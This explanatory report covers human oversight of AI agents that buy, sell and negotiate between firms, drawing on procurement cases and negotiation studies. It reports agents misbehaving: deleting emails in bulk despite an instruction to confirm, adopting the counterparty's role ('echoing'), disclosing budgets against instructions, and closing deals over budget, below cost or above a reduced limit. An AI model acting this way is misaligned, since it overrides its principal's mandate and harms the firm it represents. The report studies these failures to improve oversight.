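# Human oversight of AI agents that deal with each other on behalf of firms

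## What is an ecosystem of AI agents, and how does it differ from an AI assistant?

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that pursues a goal over several steps and uses tools to do things such as search a catalogue, send an email, fill in an order form or make a payment. Companies are beginning to let agents buy, sell and negotiate for them, and some expect that their agents will soon deal with the other party's agents. An agent ecosystem consists of many agents that different parties build and run for their own ends, and that find, instruct, bargain with or pay one another. Human oversight of these dealings means that the people responsible can see what the agents are doing, understand it and step in. How far they can do so depends mostly on who owns the agents involved.

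Unlike a program that answers questions, an agent works in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework for the Australian government, describes the steps: the model plans how to make progress, acts with the tools it has, observes what happened, and starts again. Ordinary software around the model turns its text into actions and feeds the results back. A firm can also build a stop into that software, so that a certain kind of action waits for someone's consent. The loop makes agents useful because an agent whose first attempt fails can try another way, but it also means that nobody has written down in advance exactly what the agent will do.

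An agent's principal is the person or firm it acts for. The counterparty is the firm on the other side of a dealing, whether a person or an agent represents it. A mandate is the recorded statement of what an agent may do for its principal. It sets out the purpose, the limits, the duration, and the matters reserved for a person. Lawyers use "agent" to mean someone with the power to bind another in contract. Whether an AI agent has anything like that power is a separate question, so "agent in law" refers to the legal sense here.

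No mandate can spell out a person's preference for every choice an agent might face. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, compare this to the difficulty, familiar to economists, of writing a contract that provides for every contingency. The agent fills the gaps as it works, perhaps not in the way its principal had in mind. A human buyer fills gaps too, but usually has some years' experience of what the firm will tolerate. As Reid and colleagues note, an agent does not know a firm's standards of conduct unless someone supplies them.

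### One user, one firm, two firms

The simplest arrangement is an assistant that does one task for one user. The user asks it to summarise a contract or find a flight, reads the result and says if it is wrong. *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025), a study from the software company Salesforce, points out that the user contributes a lot to such a conversation, because feedback accumulates with every reply and keeps the agent on course, often subtly.

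A user loses some control when an AI assistant acts instead of only answering. *Trust Issues Could Make or Break Agentic Commerce* (Stewart Gloster, Dhamani and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Summer Yue, a director at Meta's superintelligence lab, told an agent to confirm before acting on her email. The inbox was so large that the agent lost the instruction while working through it and began deleting messages in bulk. Still, one person owned the task, the agent and the inbox, and she could see what was going wrong.

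In a team of agents inside one firm, the agents share a goal and an owner, and one of them passes work to others. When an agent hands on part of its task and authority, it creates a delegation chain, which brings a new kind of mistake. Reid and colleagues give the example of a contractor who asks the company chatbot for a trip to Sydney. The chatbot forwards the request in plain prose to a booking agent but leaves out the departure airport and the class of travel. The booking agent assumes the usual case, an executive leaving from head office, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. A supervisor who read only one agent's log would see little wrong, because no single log records the whole decision. More agents also produce more messages to read.

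The firm keeps control of the whole system. It can replace the prose with a form that halts the booking if the "departure airport" field is empty. It can also read both logs, test the agents together and switch them all off. The firm that puts agents to work is called the deployer. It may have bought them from a provider, the company that supplies the model or the finished agent, but it still decides what they may do.

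Agents of different firms have no common owner, and Shekkizhar and colleagues designed their experiments to reflect this. Each agent has its own identity, objective and tools, and a private score for how good an outcome is for its side. The agents exchange only messages, and neither can access the other's tools, calculations or reasoning. Their interests compete but are not wholly opposed. For example, a hotel guest may gladly pay more for a room with a view, which benefits both sides. But each side also has information that would put it at a disadvantage if shared, such as the most a buyer would pay.

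When agents from different firms deal with each other, no single person sees both sides or can correct both agents, however diligently each firm supervises its own. Reid and colleagues explain that each firm's logs, identity checks and monitoring cover only its own side. Once an agent has made a commitment to another firm, the firm it acts for cannot take it back alone. It needs the counterparty's cooperation, a dispute procedure or a court, all of which move at human speed.

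Their example is an order for coffee with the quantity "18" and the delivery date "03-07-2026". The buyer's side reads this as 18 bags on 7 March, and the supplier's side reads it as 18 crates on 3 July. The form is complete, which would have been enough to save the Sydney trip but doesn't prevent this error, and each firm's log shows an orderly transaction. Anyone who could see both readings would catch the error at once, but each company has only its own.

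Oversight is a little easier in some markets. Where firms deal through a marketplace or under a common agreement, the operator may see the traffic between agents, and the rules can require members to share records or define their terms. But the operator would seldom have the mandate each member gave its agent, and without it, a bad deal can be hard to tell from a good one. On the open internet, agents may meet with no common rules at all.

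Escalation, in which an agent hands a decision to a person, also gets harder. Salesforce's *The A2A Semantic Layer* treats it as a solved problem for a single agent, though the inbox episode suggests that this is too generous. The paper treats it as an open problem when two agents with competing principals both lack the information they need to proceed. Salesforce proposes a joint request that presents both sides' perspectives to people at the same time. It gives no test results for this plan, which conflicts with the secrecy between the firms because a useful joint request might have to reveal why each side is stuck.

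A firm can also become part of an ecosystem of agents without choosing to. If a supplier builds a service agent for human callers and a customer sends an agent instead, two agents are dealing with each other across a company boundary, and the supplier may not know it.

### What changes when both sides are businesses

Much of the research uses consumer settings. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), an open-source environment for simulating markets of AI agents, starts from platforms that connect consumers with businesses. Of the three sales settings in the experiments by Shekkizhar and colleagues, two are consumer purchases (hotel rooms and cars) and the third is supply-chain purchasing. Salesforce holds that the same dynamics appear between merchant and supplier. That may well be true of how the models behave, but the circumstances differ in ways that matter for oversight.

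Sums tend to be larger in deals between firms, and orders repeat. Many orders fall under a standing contract that already fixes quality, liability and payment terms. This leaves an agent less to negotiate, but a term it concedes may carry over into every later order.

Firms also divide up decisions that a private shopper makes alone. One employee requests a large purchase and another approves it, so that nobody can do both. An agent that finds the supplier, settles the price and releases the payment removes this separation unless someone builds it into the agent's permissions. Firms at least have existing approval rules to work from, while a consumer who installs an agent has no compliance department to answer to.

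Trade secrets are also at risk. An agent bargains better if it knows confidential facts, such as the highest price its firm would pay, the stock level, or the date on which a production line would stop. The counterparty could profit from any of these, and its agent may simply ask for them. Salesforce describes a ploy in which one agent invites the other to share some background so that it can make a fair offer.

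Finally, consumer law often lets people undo a bad purchase. In the European Union, someone who buys online for private use can usually cancel within 14 days without giving a reason. A company has no such general right and depends mostly on its contract, although some countries extend parts of consumer protection to small firms.

### An invented order for 50,000 cartons

People can supervise an agent before, during or after its actions. Under prior approval, the agent waits for a person's consent before acting. Under live monitoring, the agent acts while a person watches and can stop it. In an audit, a person examines records after the agent has acted. Atlassian's *Human-in-the-loop patterns for AI agents in Jira*, a software vendor's guide, uses the common labels human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-out-of-the-loop, though the last still needs a human to read the logs. MDDI's *Singapore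 Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, an announcement from the country's digital ministry, advises firms to limit their agents' powers and to define the checkpoints that require human approval.

In an invented example, a food company's buying agent seeks 50,000 cartons from a packaging supplier's selling agent. The buying agent's mandate lets it pay up to €0.42 a carton and €21,000 in total. It must secure delivery within 30 days and cannot commit the company for more than 12 months. Anything outside these limits goes to the purchasing manager. Since 50,000 cartons at €0.42 each come to exactly €21,000, paying the top price leaves no room for a delivery charge. The selling agent has its own mandate, which the food company cannot see and which forbids any price below €0.37.

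The deal begins with discovery, when the buying agent searches for suppliers that make the right carton. A person can guide this search beforehand with a list of approved firms. In the next stage, identification, each agent obtains evidence of which firm the other represents. An agent card can help here. It is a standard description of an agent's capabilities, limits and authority to make commitments for its firm, and Salesforce's *The New AI Trust Architecture* compares it to a résumé. Like a résumé, the card needs checking, and the first order from a new supplier is a good time for a person to do that.

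Then the agents exchange offers. The selling agent opens at €0.46 a carton and the buying agent at €0.38. Any price from €0.37 to €0.42 would satisfy both mandates. Across the whole order, that range is worth €2,500, which is the most that a leaked price limit could cost either firm. The selling agent then proposes €0.39 if the food company commits to two years. The price is good, but the two-year commitment is outside the buying agent's mandate. The agent must decline or escalate to the purchasing manager, who may know that the product is about to be discontinued or that the firm would welcome a two-year price. Someone monitoring the exchange live could also step in, if they read quickly enough.

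Suppose instead that the selling agent won't go below €0.43. The order would cost €21,500, and the buying agent would end the talks, as its mandate requires. But a manager with an empty warehouse might gladly pay the extra €500. Salesforce lists the moment before an agent walks away as a possible point for escalation, along with mid-negotiation and final approval. This point is easy to overlook because no money has moved.

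Suppose the agents settle on €0.41, or €20,500 in all, with delivery in 28 days. Once they agree, the food company can no longer change its mind alone, so prior approval is most useful just before that point. Reid and colleagues suggest that both agents first issue a structured statement of the terms, which people can review and which might catch a mix-up between crates and bags. The agent's authority also needs rechecking before it agrees. In another of their examples, a firm cuts its buying agent's limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during several days of talks. The agent checked the limit only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit.

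Payment comes next, and *Unlocking the agent-to-agent AI opportunity*, from the Australian bank CommBank, describes it as a natural point for firms that are starting out to intervene. That is probably true for an agent that books travel on a corporate card. Intervening at payment may be too late for an order of cartons, because suppliers often send the invoice after they have made and delivered the goods. The manager can withhold payment, but the food company may still owe the money.

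Afterwards, the food company keeps the mandate, its agent's log, the messages and the invoice. An auditor can use these to check that the price stayed within the limit and trace how the agent arrived at it. The supplier keeps its own file. Both files contain the messages, but each side's limits and reasoning appear only in its own.

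## How far do firms already let AI agents deal with other firms?

Large companies already let software settle terms with their suppliers, but a person nearly always negotiates for the supplier. The clearest public cases of two firms' agents dealing with each other date from late 2026. One was a pilot trade in US government debt, which people approved after the agents had agreed a price. The other was a currency exercise that moved no real money.

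In the documented Walmart and Maersk cases, AI negotiation software bargains with human suppliers. Other negotiation software only advises a human negotiator and never contacts the other firm. Press coverage can give the impression that firms' agents already bargain with each other. *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026), from the payments news service PYMNTS, reports that Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone run AI negotiators at scale, then turns to an MIT experiment in which agents bargained with one another.

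The difference matters for oversight. A negotiator who takes advice from software still makes the deal. When an agent bargains with a human supplier, the supplier may notice something odd, but works for the other side. When both sides use agents, there may be no person in the conversation to notice.

### Three stages of autonomy

*How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (Revilla and Saenz, 2025) describes three stages companies go through as they hand more of the work to AI.

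In the assisted stage, the software doesn't deal with other firms directly. A multinational utility uses a system from Luminance, a legal software company, to spot commercial risks and contracts that it could renew early at a discount. The system drafts the renewal and may prepare the email, but doesn't send either. Regrello, which sells software to manufacturers, has agents that draft terms, compare clauses and gather approvals. Its system can also model how a 15% tariff on key materials would affect costs, but people renegotiate the contracts.

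A semi-autonomous system may accept clauses that the firm has approved in advance, or move a price within limits that people set. People also still judge the risks. Vodafone and Deutsche Telekom used such systems to negotiate maintenance and operations contracts, and NTT Data, an IT services company, worked with Luminance so that the software would reflect NTT Data's preferred positions. Revilla and Saenz also put Maersk at this semi-autonomous stage.

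Fully autonomous systems handle a negotiation from start to finish within limits, and may close dozens of deals at once. Walmart, the main example, uses AI to negotiate replenishment terms for frequently purchased, low-margin items without human approval. The other example, the chipmaker AMD, is weaker. Its software marks up confidentiality agreements by itself, but somebody still has to accept the changes.

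These stages measure how much one firm leaves to its own software, not whether the other side uses AI too, so a "fully autonomous" negotiator may deal only with people. Revilla and Saenz seem uneasy about the last stage, because they warn in their advice on regulation that AI must not send contracts to suppliers without human approval. That warning is hard to reconcile with what they report about Walmart.

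### Walmart and Pactum

A big company's buyers mostly negotiate with its major suppliers, which typically make up 20% of its suppliers but account for 80% of its budget, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation*, a study with results up to 2023. The remaining "tail-end" suppliers usually get a standard contract they can't negotiate. Walmart started with these suppliers, using a chatbot from Pactum, a California company, to renegotiate their contracts in one country.

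People do most of their work before Pactum's chatbot contacts a supplier. Kahn (2021), in *This A.I. startup is saving Walmart and other big companies millions*, describes how a customer and Pactum's negotiation experts go through a series of questions. They settle what the customer wants on price, delivery, payment dates and quality guarantees, which of these it would trade for which, and what the software may never concede, all in enough detail for a program to apply. For example, the customer might offer earlier payment in return for a discount, or 60 days' written notice in place of a clause that lets it end the contract at will. Buyers and the heads of the business units also choose which suppliers to approach.

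The buyer then leaves the negotiation to the chatbot, which asks the supplier's representative questions to learn what the supplier cares about and presents alternatives. It looks for the package worth most to Walmart that the supplier will still find satisfactory. MIT Sloan Management Review describes the outcomes as deterministic, meaning that fixed rules produce them, without surprises. If so, the early Walmart system was much more limited than an agent that works out its own next step. It provides good evidence that suppliers will sign a deal they reached with a machine, but little about what a freer agent would do.

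Gizmodo's *Walmart Uses AI to Negotiate Shopping Cart Prices With Suppliers* relays a 2023 Bloomberg report in which Darren Carithers, then Walmart's senior vice president for international operations, said the company had reached deals with 68% of suppliers since the program began in 2021. At that time the software bought equipment such as shopping carts, not goods for resale. Walmart later extended it to mid-tier suppliers and more countries. The replenishment deals that Revilla and Saenz describe seem to cover goods for the shelves, which would be a considerable step beyond shopping carts.

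Suppliers seem to like Walmart's negotiation chatbot. Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors* reports, citing Bloomberg, that about 75% preferred it to a human. MIT Sloan Management Review cites surveys in which 83% liked being able to make a counteroffer. These results are less surprising given that most of the tail-end suppliers had never had the chance to negotiate with Walmart, and would probably have had to fill in a form if there were no chatbot.

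The savings are harder to determine. *Enterprise procurement, already autonomous*, on Pactum's own website, gives the most recent range, which covers all its customers.

| Date | Reported gain | Who gave the figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 2.8% to 6.8% in profitability per deal, for a large customer like Walmart | Pactum's cofounder Martin Rand, to Kahn |
| 2023 | 3% on average at Walmart | Pactum, according to Fox Business; Bloomberg, according to Gizmodo |
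| 2023 | 7% to 10% on average at Walmart | MIT Sloan Management Review |
| Late 2026 | Cost reductions of 1% to 7%, typical across all customers | Pactum |

The two Walmart averages from 2023 almost certainly cover different contracts or count gains differently. The higher one may include the larger suppliers that Walmart added later, or put a value on terms other than price. The counting method also affects the vendor's income, because under one contract that Kahn describes, Pactum took 25% of the customer's first-year gains. All these figures appear to come from the companies involved, so 3% is the safer average to use for 2023.

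The evidence for how widely Walmart now uses Pactum's software comes from Pactum itself. Modern Retail's *AI is now doing parts of merchants’ jobs, managing products and vendors* (2026) cites Pactum's website for the claim that Walmart has used the software to extend payment terms across thousands of suppliers. Pactum also reports that 82% of suppliers in a Walmart payment-terms campaign preferred its software to a person. This is surprising, because extended payment terms make suppliers wait longer for their money.

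Pactum claims that more than 50 large enterprises run $55 billion of spending through its products. Agents may not have negotiated all of that spending, because the products also do other work, such as checking employees' purchase requests at the utility company SUEZ. Pactum's *Capture savings your team could never reach* reports that agents sending one request to many suppliers at once have run more than 50,000 negotiations and won more than $21 million in discounts, or about $420 per negotiation. This average understates what customers gained, because some of the negotiations were about payment dates instead of discounts, but it still suggests that most of these deals are small.

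Only 63% of the suppliers that these agents contact start a negotiation, so no more than 63% can reach a deal. Carithers put the share that reached a deal with Walmart at 68%. Suppliers may find Walmart harder to ignore, or he may have left out those that never replied. Honeywell's negotiations were larger, with more than 2,500 covering nearly $500 million of spending, or roughly $200,000 each. According to Pactum, the customer in all these campaigns sets the limits before launch, and the system refers anything outside them to the customer's staff and records every offer and counteroffer.

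### Maersk, where a person approves the result

In 2021, Kahn reported that Maersk, the Danish shipping company, was planning to test Pactum's software. By 2023, Maersk was using an AI chatbot mainly for inland transport, where there is too little traffic to justify an auction. Maersk first awards a region to a supplier, and the chatbot leads the negotiation when Maersk needs that supplier. Revilla and Saenz report that the system got better prices after more rounds with the same supplier, and that a human expert approves the final agreement.

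At Maersk, people therefore choose the supplier before the agent negotiates, and an expert approves the deal afterwards. Approval should be fairly easy, since the expert is looking at a price from a known haulier in a known region. MIT Sloan Management Review's account, in which the buyer steps out once the chatbot is running, need not conflict with this, because a buyer can leave the talks and return to review the result.

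The totals that Maersk and Walmart International give for automated negotiations don't show how much business went through AI agents. Maersk automated negotiations on $1 billion of annual spending, with savings of 7% to 8%, and had run over 10,000 electronic auctions by June 2023. In an electronic auction, human suppliers bid against one another under fixed rules, and the software tracks the bids but doesn't bargain. Walmart International's total of over $7 billion also comes from a programme in which auctions were prominent.

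A teaching case from the Thunderbird School of Global Management finds that the Walmart and Maersk pilots brought savings and higher supplier engagement, but also difficulty in maintaining relationships with suppliers. Kahn notes that some contractors may take offence at being left with a chatbot. A preference survey could easily miss these contractors if they never took part.

### Agents on both sides

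The best example so far involves Bank of New York Mellon (BNY) and Microsoft. The Business Times' *AI agents in bond market arrive with a stealthy Microsoft trade* describes how Microsoft's treasury department, which invests the company's cash, gave an agent limits for an acceptable trade. That agent and BNY's agent negotiated a price for a US Treasury security, and people then approved the trade. The two companies call it the first of its kind, which suggests such deals are rare.

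The agents dealt through a control layer supplied by BNY, not over the open internet. It admitted only authorised agents and let both sides confirm that they understood the proposed terms the same way. A check like this would have caught the coffee order in which one firm meant bags and the other crates. PYMNTS's *BNY and Microsoft Let AI Agents Haggle Over Treasurys* adds that the system records the messages, the control checks and the human decisions. These records make the deal easier to audit, but BNY both operated the channel and was a party to the trade.

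Treasury bills are also easy to trade. Every bill of the same issue is identical, and traders can compare the price with a busy public market. The person approving the trade did not have to consider whether a shipment would arrive on time. BNY wants to extend the system to collateral terms and contract negotiations, where an approver would have much more to judge.

JPMorgan and the South Korean company Hyundai Card went less far, testing their agents in a simulation. Business Standard's *JPMorgan, Hyundai Card test AI agents that can execute forex deals* describes the test, which used two imaginary overseas subsidiaries. When one subsidiary's balance fell too low, a Hyundai Card agent compared banks' exchange rates and told an agent at Kinexys, JPMorgan's blockchain business, to convert and transfer the money. The Kinexys agent checked the Hyundai Card agent's identity and authority. It automatically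 carried out requests that were within set limits, and referred others to a person or rejected them.

Kinexys developed the agents, and they did not negotiate with each other. The companies plan to test negotiation and direct payment between agents in the first half of 2027. Wee Kee Toh of Kinexys told CNBC that technology was not the biggest hurdle, and pointed to accountability and the risks of letting agents execute transactions without direct human oversight.

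Some developers would keep the binding step away from agents. Cognizant's *A Deterministic Arbiter for Transactions in an Agentic Marketplace* (2026) says consumer agents that complete transactions "are not practical yet", partly because people don't trust them with money or binding prices. In its demonstration, agents search and talk, but ordinary code sets the price. The code compares the seller's secret floor with the buyer's secret ceiling, or with the catalogue price if that is lower. If the floor is no higher, the code picks the midpoint between the two, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains.

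For the 50,000 cartons, the buyer's ceiling was €21,000 and the seller's floor was €18,500, so the code would set the price at the midpoint, €19,750, and no agent could be talked into a worse one. But both firms would have to trust the code with their limits, and each would have a reason to misstate its own. A seller that gave its floor as €20,000 would get €20,500.

Salesforce, which sells AI agents, wrote in 2026 that the frameworks for negotiation between companies' agents do not yet exist. But in 2023 the head of Genuine Cable Group, an American company, told MIT Sloan Management Review that he expected his customers to use chatbots to negotiate with him. His company was then training a chatbot to negotiate with its suppliers.

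The same distinctions apply to surveys and forecasts of adoption. Revilla and Saenz cite a prediction by the research firm Gartner that half of all companies will use AI tools to help negotiate supplier contracts by 2027. A company whose software only drafts emails could count towards that half. PYMNTS found that 32% of chief financial officers were highly interested in agents for managing company cash, and that 47% would give such agents no access. Those answers measure willingness, and the number of firms that run agents at scale could be quite different.

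### Paying for data and software

An agent may also buy what it needs for its own work. The food company's buying agent might pay another firm's computer for a data check on a new carton supplier, at a fixed price, so there is no negotiation. According to PYMNTS, agents could pay individually for things such as software use, data checks and API calls (requests from one program to another). It regards corporate finance and procurement as the first serious test cases.

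One method is x402, a protocol for tiny payments over the web. The agent requests a service, the seller's server replies with a price, and the agent pays and receives the service. This suits purchases that cost less than a cent, which are too small to invoice. There is little evidence that firms use x402 at scale for ordinary business, and it fits poorly with how they keep accounts. PYMNTS expects firms to want spending limits, licensing agreements, and payments grouped into batches with a daily file that staff can reconcile against a budget. They would also need to know which department pays, and what happens when a service fails after the agent has paid for it. An agent that retries after each failure could pay many times for a service that doesn't work.

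## Do agents keep to their own side's interests when they bargain with each other?

Agents usually bargain for their own side, but not reliably enough for a firm to assume they will. In experiments, some began acting in the role of the agent they were talking to, and some spent more than their budget. In simple tests, at least, the most capable recent models rarely accept a deal that loses money, but they differ a lot in how good a deal they get. Almost all of these negotiations end in an agreement, so a supervisor who only checks whether a deal closed will miss most of what went wrong.

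Most of the evidence comes from simulations, and much of it concerns consumer purchases. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between a supplier's agent and a buyer's, all of them over business purchases.

### Agents that slide into the other side's role

Echoing occurs when an agent slips from its own role into that of the agent it is talking to. In one simulated hotel booking, the hotel's agent confirmed a room, and the customer's agent answered that it looked forward to welcoming the guest.

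Shekkizhar and colleagues paired 22 versions of the customer's agent with three versions of the seller's, and ran more than 2,500 conversations across the 66 configurations. The models came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, and included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The agents negotiated the hotel, car and supply-chain deals and, for comparison, held medical consultations with nothing to sell. A hotel customer's agent had a private scoring rule that gave it one point for every dollar it stayed under budget and five for each amenity its principal required.

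To detect echoing, the researchers had another model, GPT-4o, read each finished conversation and decide whether either agent had spoken or acted as the other side would, and if so, which agent and in which message. AI researchers then read 150 of the conversations without seeing GPT-4o's verdicts, and agreed with it on 91% of them. Where GPT-4o had reported echoing, they agreed 87% of the time, so some of the reported cases are false alarms. But GPT-4o reported echoing least often of the four models the researchers tried as judges. On the same sample, it found echoing in 28% of conversations, Claude Haiku in 41% and GPT-4.1 in 46%. The exact rates are uncertain, but all four judges found echoing in many conversations.

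Echoing rates ranged from 5% to 70%, depending mostly on the model. Gemini-2.5-Flash echoed the most, at 64% to 73% in every sales setting, while GPT-5 stayed between 2% and 10%. Model size didn't explain the difference, because Meta's small Llama 3.1 models echoed in about a tenth of their conversations, less often than many larger models.

Reasoning before answering helped models stay on their own side only a little. Reasoning models echoed in 32.8% of conversations and the others in 37.7%, and increasing the reasoning effort made no difference. When the team read the models' reasoning, it found few signs that they checked whether a reply suited their role. Clearer instructions also had limited success. An explicit statement that the agent represented only the customer and had no responsibility for the hotel's revenue helped some models but did little for Gemini-2.5-Flash.

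On average, echoing began after about seven turns of conversation. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 rarely echoed, but when they did, it began around the third or fourth turn. A firm that tests its buying agent in short conversations could easily miss the problem.

Customers' agents echoed more than sellers' agents did. Shekkizhar and colleagues suspect that this comes from training, in which models mostly learn to serve human customers and seldom practice acting as customers. *SPASM* (2026), which deals with simulated conversations between models, offers a similar explanation, in which a model playing a client goes back to behaving like an assistant. It adds that each agent reads the other's words, so a small slip by one can spread to the other and grow. These are hypotheses, but if the one about training is right, firms should worry more about their buying agents than their selling agents.

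The most effective remedy in the study was a form that the agent filled in with every reply. The agent stated its role in one field and wrote its message in another, and only the message went to the other side. Echoing then fell to 9%, but this test covered only GPT and Claude Sonnet models, because the Gemini 2.5 models had trouble using tools and filling in the form at the same time. The test therefore left out the model with the highest echoing rate, so it does not show that the form cuts echoing from 70% to 9%. Reminders of the agent's identity, inserted every few turns, disrupted the conversation and sometimes made the confusion worse.

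### Echoing in supply-chain purchasing

Supply-chain purchasing had the lowest echoing rates of the three sales settings for every model except Gemini-2.5-Flash. GPT-4o, for example, echoed in 17% of supply-chain conversations, compared with 25% of hotel bookings and 58% of car sales. The human readers also agreed with the judge most often in this setting, on 93% of conversations. Shekkizhar and colleagues think the models echo less here because both agents speak for businesses, a role closer to those the models learned in training.

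This is good news for firms, but 17% is still about one conversation in six. The failures can be strange. In one case, a buying agent built on OpenAI's o3 model, at its highest reasoning effort, was looking for lithium-ion cells. The supplier's agent replied that it had no details of them in its catalogue. The buying agent then wrote "we can meet your requirements" and made a formal offer to sell 100,000 cells for $320,000, with delivery in 25 days, although neither side had any cells to sell.

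Echoing doesn't always harm the principal whose agent does it. In one car sale, the dealer's agent asked $35,500 for a car and another $500 for a backup camera. The buyer's agent started talking like a dealer and offered to include the camera for a total of $35,000. The dealer's agent called this a great deal and went to prepare the paperwork, so the buyer saved $1,000. The echoing rates measure how often agents change role, and the financial loss could be much smaller than those rates suggest or fall on the other side. An agent that loses track of whom it represents is still a problem for its supervisor, even when the result happens to favor its principal.

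### Agents that stay in role and give too much away

An agent can remember whom it represents and still bargain badly. In a conversation that Shekkizhar and colleagues present as a success, the customer's agent tells the hotel that $170 a night is pushing its budget, then accepts $175 with breakfast included. Breakfast may well have been worth the money, but the agent had revealed roughly where its limit was.

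In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, the same Salesforce researchers (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) later looked at this more directly by having agents negotiate ten terms of a car purchase, such as price, delivery date and warranty. They gave neither agent, one agent or both a ranked list of the other side's priorities, and ran 100 negotiations for each arrangement. A good negotiator would use the list to concede what matters little to its own side in return for something valuable.

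In tests by Cosentino and colleagues, agents did not reliably keep to their own side's interests. When only the seller's agent had a list of the other side's priorities, the buyer did better than when neither agent had one, and the seller did worse. The seller's agent understood the list, since its reasoning often named the buyer's priorities early on, but it used the information to please the buyer and often failed to ask for enough in return. The final terms depended more on the first price mentioned than on what either side valued. When the agents had to state what they would give and ask for before each offer, individual offers looked more strategic, but the final agreements were no more efficient.

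The researchers used Qwen3-235B and repeated the tests on DeepSeek-R1, both models from 2025. Newer models may do better, but they can still be too responsive to the other side's tone. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each bargained against a program that made its decisions by fixed rules and used GPT-5.2 only to put them into words. This is less realistic than two agents bargaining, but because the researchers knew the program's secret limit, they could calculate how much of the available gain each agent won.

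In some versions, the program's messages gave clues to how tough or accommodating it was. All 13 models won less on average when they had these clues, even though the clues should have helped them, because friendly language led them to concede too much. The losses were modest, about 1 to 6 percentage points of the available gain, and for four models they could have been due to chance. An agent on the other side could win concessions with a friendly tone in the same way, whether or not its firm intended it.

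Agents may also bargain less hard for buyers with larger budgets. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) simulated purchases of electronics, vehicles and property in *The Automated but Risky Game*. The buyer's agent knew its budget, the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost, and both knew the retail price. The buyer's agent always had instructions to get the lowest possible price, but with a larger budget it tended to accept the first price it could afford. The average discount was nearly nine percentage points smaller with the largest budget than with the smallest.

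Some agents with large budgets paid more than the retail price. In the conversations that Zhu and colleagues examined, this often happened after the buyer's agent disclosed its budget when the seller's agent asked, despite instructions not to reveal it unless necessary. Four of the nine models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and the two Qwen2.5 models) overpaid at least occasionally, but the DeepSeek models and the newer OpenAI models did not. A purchasing manager who gives an agent a high price limit to allow for emergencies might find that the agent treats it as the normal price.

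### When one side has a better agent

If a firm's agent bargains worse than its counterparty's, the firm will probably get a worse deal. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with real people's belongings. In December 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, recruited 69 of its employees and gave each an agent with $100 to spend. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. The agents then posted offers and haggled in the company's messaging system. Nobody could intervene or approve a deal, and Anthropic stresses that it does not think firms should deploy agents this way.

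The company ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. In the other two, each employee had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller, weaker model. Because chance decided who got which agent, differences in the results are unlikely to come from the employees or what they owned. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real, and employees exchanged the goods after its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

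An Opus agent sold the same item for $2.68 more than a Haiku agent did, and bought it for $2.45 less. These differences are substantial, since the median price was $12. Employees with Opus also completed about two more deals each than those with Haiku. In the most striking example, a broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was.

Anthropic notes that the price comparison may partly reflect Opus finding better opportunities, because the agents were assigned at random but chose whom to deal with. The results are also hard to generalise to dealings between firms. The participants were volunteers at an AI company who had good reason to be polite to one another, and no firm had a contract or a production line at stake.

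Zhu and colleagues found losses in the same direction with older models from other providers. They compared negotiations between two DeepSeek-R1 agents with negotiations in which a weaker model replaced one of them. Weaker buyers paid about 1% to 2% more. Weaker sellers lost more, as sale prices were 7% lower with Qwen2.5-14B and 14% lower with GPT-3.5, which was already an old model in 2025.

Those percentages are of the sale price, so the seller would lose a larger share of its profit. If goods cost €80 and normally sell for €100, a 14% price cut removes 70% of the profit. But the comparison uses only the 39 cases that every pairing completed. The average payment was about $1.4 million, so property must have dominated the result. Results for software purchases or packaging orders could be quite different.

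Evidence from business purchasing makes it harder to say in advance which agent is better. Liang and Xu had agents agree on an order quantity and a total payment, and measured how they divided the joint profit. Among one provider's models, the more capable one did better. As the buyer, GPT-5-mini got 35% of the profit when dealing with GPT-5.2, while GPT-5.2 got 52% when they swapped roles.

General capability was a poor guide to choosing a bargaining agent from among different providers. Liang and Xu paired GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro and Qwen3-Max, each the most capable model they tested from its provider. Gemini-3-Pro did best, with 67% of the profit as a buyer and 48% as a seller. Qwen3-Max kept only 27% of the profit as a seller against the other two, and when it bargained with a copy of itself, the buyer took 91%.

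Other tests also suggest that firms shouldn't rely on a model's size or release date to judge how well it bargains. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found no consistent link between size and bargaining results, except among the Gemini models, but Zhu and colleagues found that larger Qwen2.5 models bargained better than smaller ones. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 won 69% of the available gain, while its successor, Opus 4.7, won 66%. GPT-5.5 won 61%, slightly less than Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight model.

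Some of the instructions a firm gives its agent can matter more than which model it uses. Liang and Xu gave each agent a number for how much each further round of bargaining reduced the value of a deal. When delay reduced the value much more for the buyer's agent than for the seller's, the buyer got 40% of the joint profit. When they swapped the numbers, the buyer got 71%. But Anthropic found that employees who told their agents to bargain aggressively got no clear benefit. An instruction about tone may change only the wording, while a figure for the loss from delay changes which offers are worth accepting. The agents in Liang and Xu's supply-chain tests also knew each other's numbers, which a counterparty in a real negotiation usually wouldn't.

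### Deals that break the principal's limits

Zhu and colleagues also measured how often their nine models went over budget or sold below cost. They included some budgets below the seller's cost, where no price could satisfy both sides and the agents should have given up.

| Model | Over budget as buyer (%) | Below cost as seller (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36 | 1.79 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53 | 0.87 |
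| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18 | 0.71 |
| o3 | 2.73 | 0.46 |
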